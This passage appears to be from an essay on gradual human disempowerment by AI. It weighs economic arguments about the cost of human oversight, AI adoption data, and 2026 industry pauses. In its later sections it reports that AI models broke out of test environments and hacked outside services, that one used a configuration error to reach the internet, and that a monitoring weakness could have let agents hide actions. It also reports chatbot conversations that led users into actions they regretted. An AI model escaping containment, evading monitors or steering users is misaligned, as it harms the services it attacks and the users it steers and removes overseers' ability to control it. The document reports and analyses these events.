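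Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to adopt AI because a trained system can be copied for the price of computing power, while a person needs years of training. Students may also stop preparing for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to buy machines. Governments would face the military and economic pressure that Allan Dafoe described.

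Butler thought that machines' need for people both bound people and protected them. A stoker had to keep feeding the engine, but because the engine depended on him, he could also stop the train. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who no longer have to do such work and have lost the bargaining power that came with it. This can go badly, as it did for the animals Butler compared people to. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work.

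Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares in the companies whose machines replace them. The argument therefore depends on how much of people's influence comes from their work and how much from rights they would keep without it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the influence from work is hard to see because it has always been present. Their closest comparison is with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens. The evidence on oil is disputed. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

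Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory, because most do no paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that other people still pay the taxes and staff the army, and that nobody has seen how long elections would matter if almost everyone stopped doing paid work.

### When checking stops being worth the money

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, described how relying on AI could lead people to rely on it more. A company first uses AI to write emails, then to run projects, departments and supply chains. Work speeds up, so managers need more AI to keep pace with the AI they already have. As people lose the skills to take over, switching the systems off would do more damage, much as nobody can now shut down a power grid without enormous harm. Armed forces that gave up AI would be outmatched by those that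 kept it. Each step looks sensible at the time because it saves money or avoids losing to a rival.

This could happen even where every manager wants people to stay in charge. Suppose a company's AI makes purchasing decisions and a person can check each one for £1. Assume, generously, that the person catches every mistake.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Cost to the company of each mistake | Total cost of mistakes | Cost of checking all 1,000 | Does checking pay? |
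|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £200 | £4,000 | £1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | £200 | £400 | £1,000 | No |
| 2 | £10,000 | £20,000 | £1,000 | Yes |

When the AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a company that dismisses the people who check its work loses money. Once the AI makes only two, a company that keeps its checkers wastes £600 on every 1,000 decisions, and a rival without them can charge less. Companies therefore dismiss their checkers because the AI has improved, and if its performance later gets worse, they may have nobody left who would notice.

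In the third row, mistakes cost so much that checking still saves money with the better machine. But if customers bear £9,900 of the £10,000 cost of each mistake, the company loses only £200 per 1,000 decisions and has no financial reason to check. A law requiring the company to compensate customers in full would restore that reason. So Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the direction of the pressure, but how far it goes depends partly on who pays for mistakes.

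### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against such forecasts in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools. They argued that organisations' use of AI changes much more slowly than what AI can do in a laboratory, because people have to redesign their work, test the results and settle who is liable. American factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange whole buildings.

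Narayanan and Kapoor also expected people to keep control because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They argued that a growing share of human work would consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, and compared this to the change from lifting loads by hand to operating a crane. In the future they described, people are still needed to attend to machines, as Butler said they were.

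Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that competition always rewards carelessness. Among companies developing driverless cars, Waymo built up a good safety record and expanded. Cruise lost its permit to operate in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the service. The public could see the injury, and regulators could revoke the permit. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that companies sometimes race to the bottom, and they wanted governments to deal with such cases industry by industry, as governments have with other dangerous products.

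A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* could accept these points about speed, since the paper's forecast does not require a sudden change. The disagreement over supervision is more fundamental. Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could properly check a computer that was installed because it made better decisions than they did. A crane operator, by contrast, can at least see where the load is. Human supervisors would also have to remain cheaper or better than AI systems that could do the same job. Eliot's narrator and his friend Trost had a similar disagreement about whether people would keep finding harder work to do.

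Earlier failed forecasts are a reason for caution. Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists had expected nuclear apocalypse, and neither had arrived. Confident predictions about technology often fail, but that doesn't show which part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is wrong.

Owning enough capital could protect people who no longer earn wages. At a return of 4% a year, a household needs £750,000 in shares to receive £30,000. Most households own far less, so they would need either large-scale redistribution before their wages disappeared or a reliable income from the state afterwards. Voters could demand both while their work and taxes still mattered. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a later generation would find it harder to win the same terms.

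### How far people have handed over work and decisions

Most EU firms with at least ten employees did not use AI in 2025. According to the EU's statistical office, 20% used some form of AI that year, up from 13.5% the year before. Among large firms, 55% did. These figures are a poor measure of how many decisions AI makes, because a firm counts as a user even if it only uses one program to translate its letters.

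Labour's share of income has not collapsed either. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American output for over a century. A narrower official measure, which covers American business outside farming, was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that decline happened after 2000 but before companies had useful chatbots, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. Total pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If output grows from £100 billion to £120 billion and labour's share falls from 60% to 54%, workers together receive £4.8 billion more.

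Some people already let chatbots make personal decisions. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs, adopt values that weren't their own or take actions they would not otherwise have chosen. They found a severe risk of such actions in about one in 6,000 conversations. Some users sent people close to them messages that Claude had written, and later regretted it.

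Serious cases were rare, but chatbots hold so many conversations that these cases could still add up to a large number. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, at least at the time, so a company that trained its chatbot only to please users might make the problem worse. The researchers used AI to classify the conversations and could not tell what users would have done without the chatbot.

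Producing more software can leave people with more to check. In a 2025 study, Hao He and colleagues compared projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Their code also became more complex and triggered more automatic warnings of possible faults, and these increases lasted. People maintaining the code later would have more to understand, whether a person or an AI had written it.

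Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a case, reported by Anthropic, in which one of the company's models designed circuits for quantum computers. The model proposed a design, got a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with nobody checking or intervening between rounds. Some of the results improved on published designs by a factor of ten or more. People had still chosen the tasks and could test the finished circuits. Checking is much harder when people can't measure success as clearly, as with a hiring decision or a new law.

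### Can AI developers stop alone?

AI companies provide a test of the claim that nobody dares to fall behind, because several of them have said they want to slow down. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy for developing more capable models. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise for cases in which it had no significant lead over a competitor. A firm in the two-firm game behaves this way when it will hold back only if doing so does not put it behind. But a company that no longer wants to keep a promise can also conveniently blame its rivals for breaking it, so the change is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to risk than of whether it could have survived falling behind.

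That July, the signatories of a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for slower AI development. They included more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. AI companies still need researchers, so these employees had some of the power that coal miners once had over the railways. They made a public appeal rather than stopping work, and their leverage would shrink if AI took over more of the research.

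OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its work in August. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software, and four other services. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, though it said Astra was not involved in the hacks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's rules committed it to pausing development at that level, and it had never before paused any part of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber risks.

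The pause was partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but Fortune reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which SmarterX says uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being watched. According to SmarterX, OpenAI aims to raise the alarm about worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, compared with the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost more than $460 million.

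OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

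Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards it was using. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

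Anthropic went further in one respect on 30 November, when it delayed a model without an incident prompting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pre-training by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

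| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model for research on improving later ones during the first 14 days after training it. If such a model makes research 50% faster, a rival that uses its own new model immediately does 21 days' work in that time, so each wait puts Anthropic about a week behind. The company can probably tolerate that delay. The announcement did not alarm investors. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16% that day, though a broker's favourable report and the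 company's entry into a share index may have helped.

A leading developer can therefore stop alone for weeks, which is longer than Butler's argument, read strictly, would allow. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, but it remained in business and among the leaders. None of the pauses shows that a company could stop alone for a year. Customers could also keep using existing models while the companies delayed new ones, so the pauses were closer to the Erewhonian author's demand for an immediate halt to progress than to Kaczynski's off switch. OpenAI's 11 days without its best models inside the company were a small test of the off switch.

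### Stopping together

On 12 September, before OpenAI's second pause, the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that in theory any of them could slow down whenever it liked. They wrote that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to a joint slowdown, and that his administration did not want to lose the country's lead over China.

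The companies were like the mill owners who would have accepted shorter hours if everyone else had to. In November, OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, but according to UA.News, it did not say what should happen to a company that broke them. Amodei said that only a law could make everyone comply, and proposed that Congress require outside testing and let a regulator block dangerous models. He also wanted companies to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

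A private agreement to slow down might be illegal, because competition law forbids rivals to restrict supply together. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. There is good reason for the ban, since German drivers paid more when petrol stations stopped undercutting one another. AI companies could also profit from restraint. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argued that a slowdown would suit them because each new model costs far more than the last.

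David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people in order to get rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok answered this kind of charge by arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the public was watching this debate and distrusted the companies. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, which would reduce his company's sales. Almost everyone who knows the industry well enough to judge has money at stake, which is a reason to have outsiders do the checking.

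An American law would not bind developers in China. Hendrycks and colleagues considered a voluntary halt by the great powers unrealistic, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They expected states to deter one another instead by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed at dominance. Rivals can sometimes verify restraint, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty, but those inspectors were counting large objects at known sites. A training run happens inside a data centre, which looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
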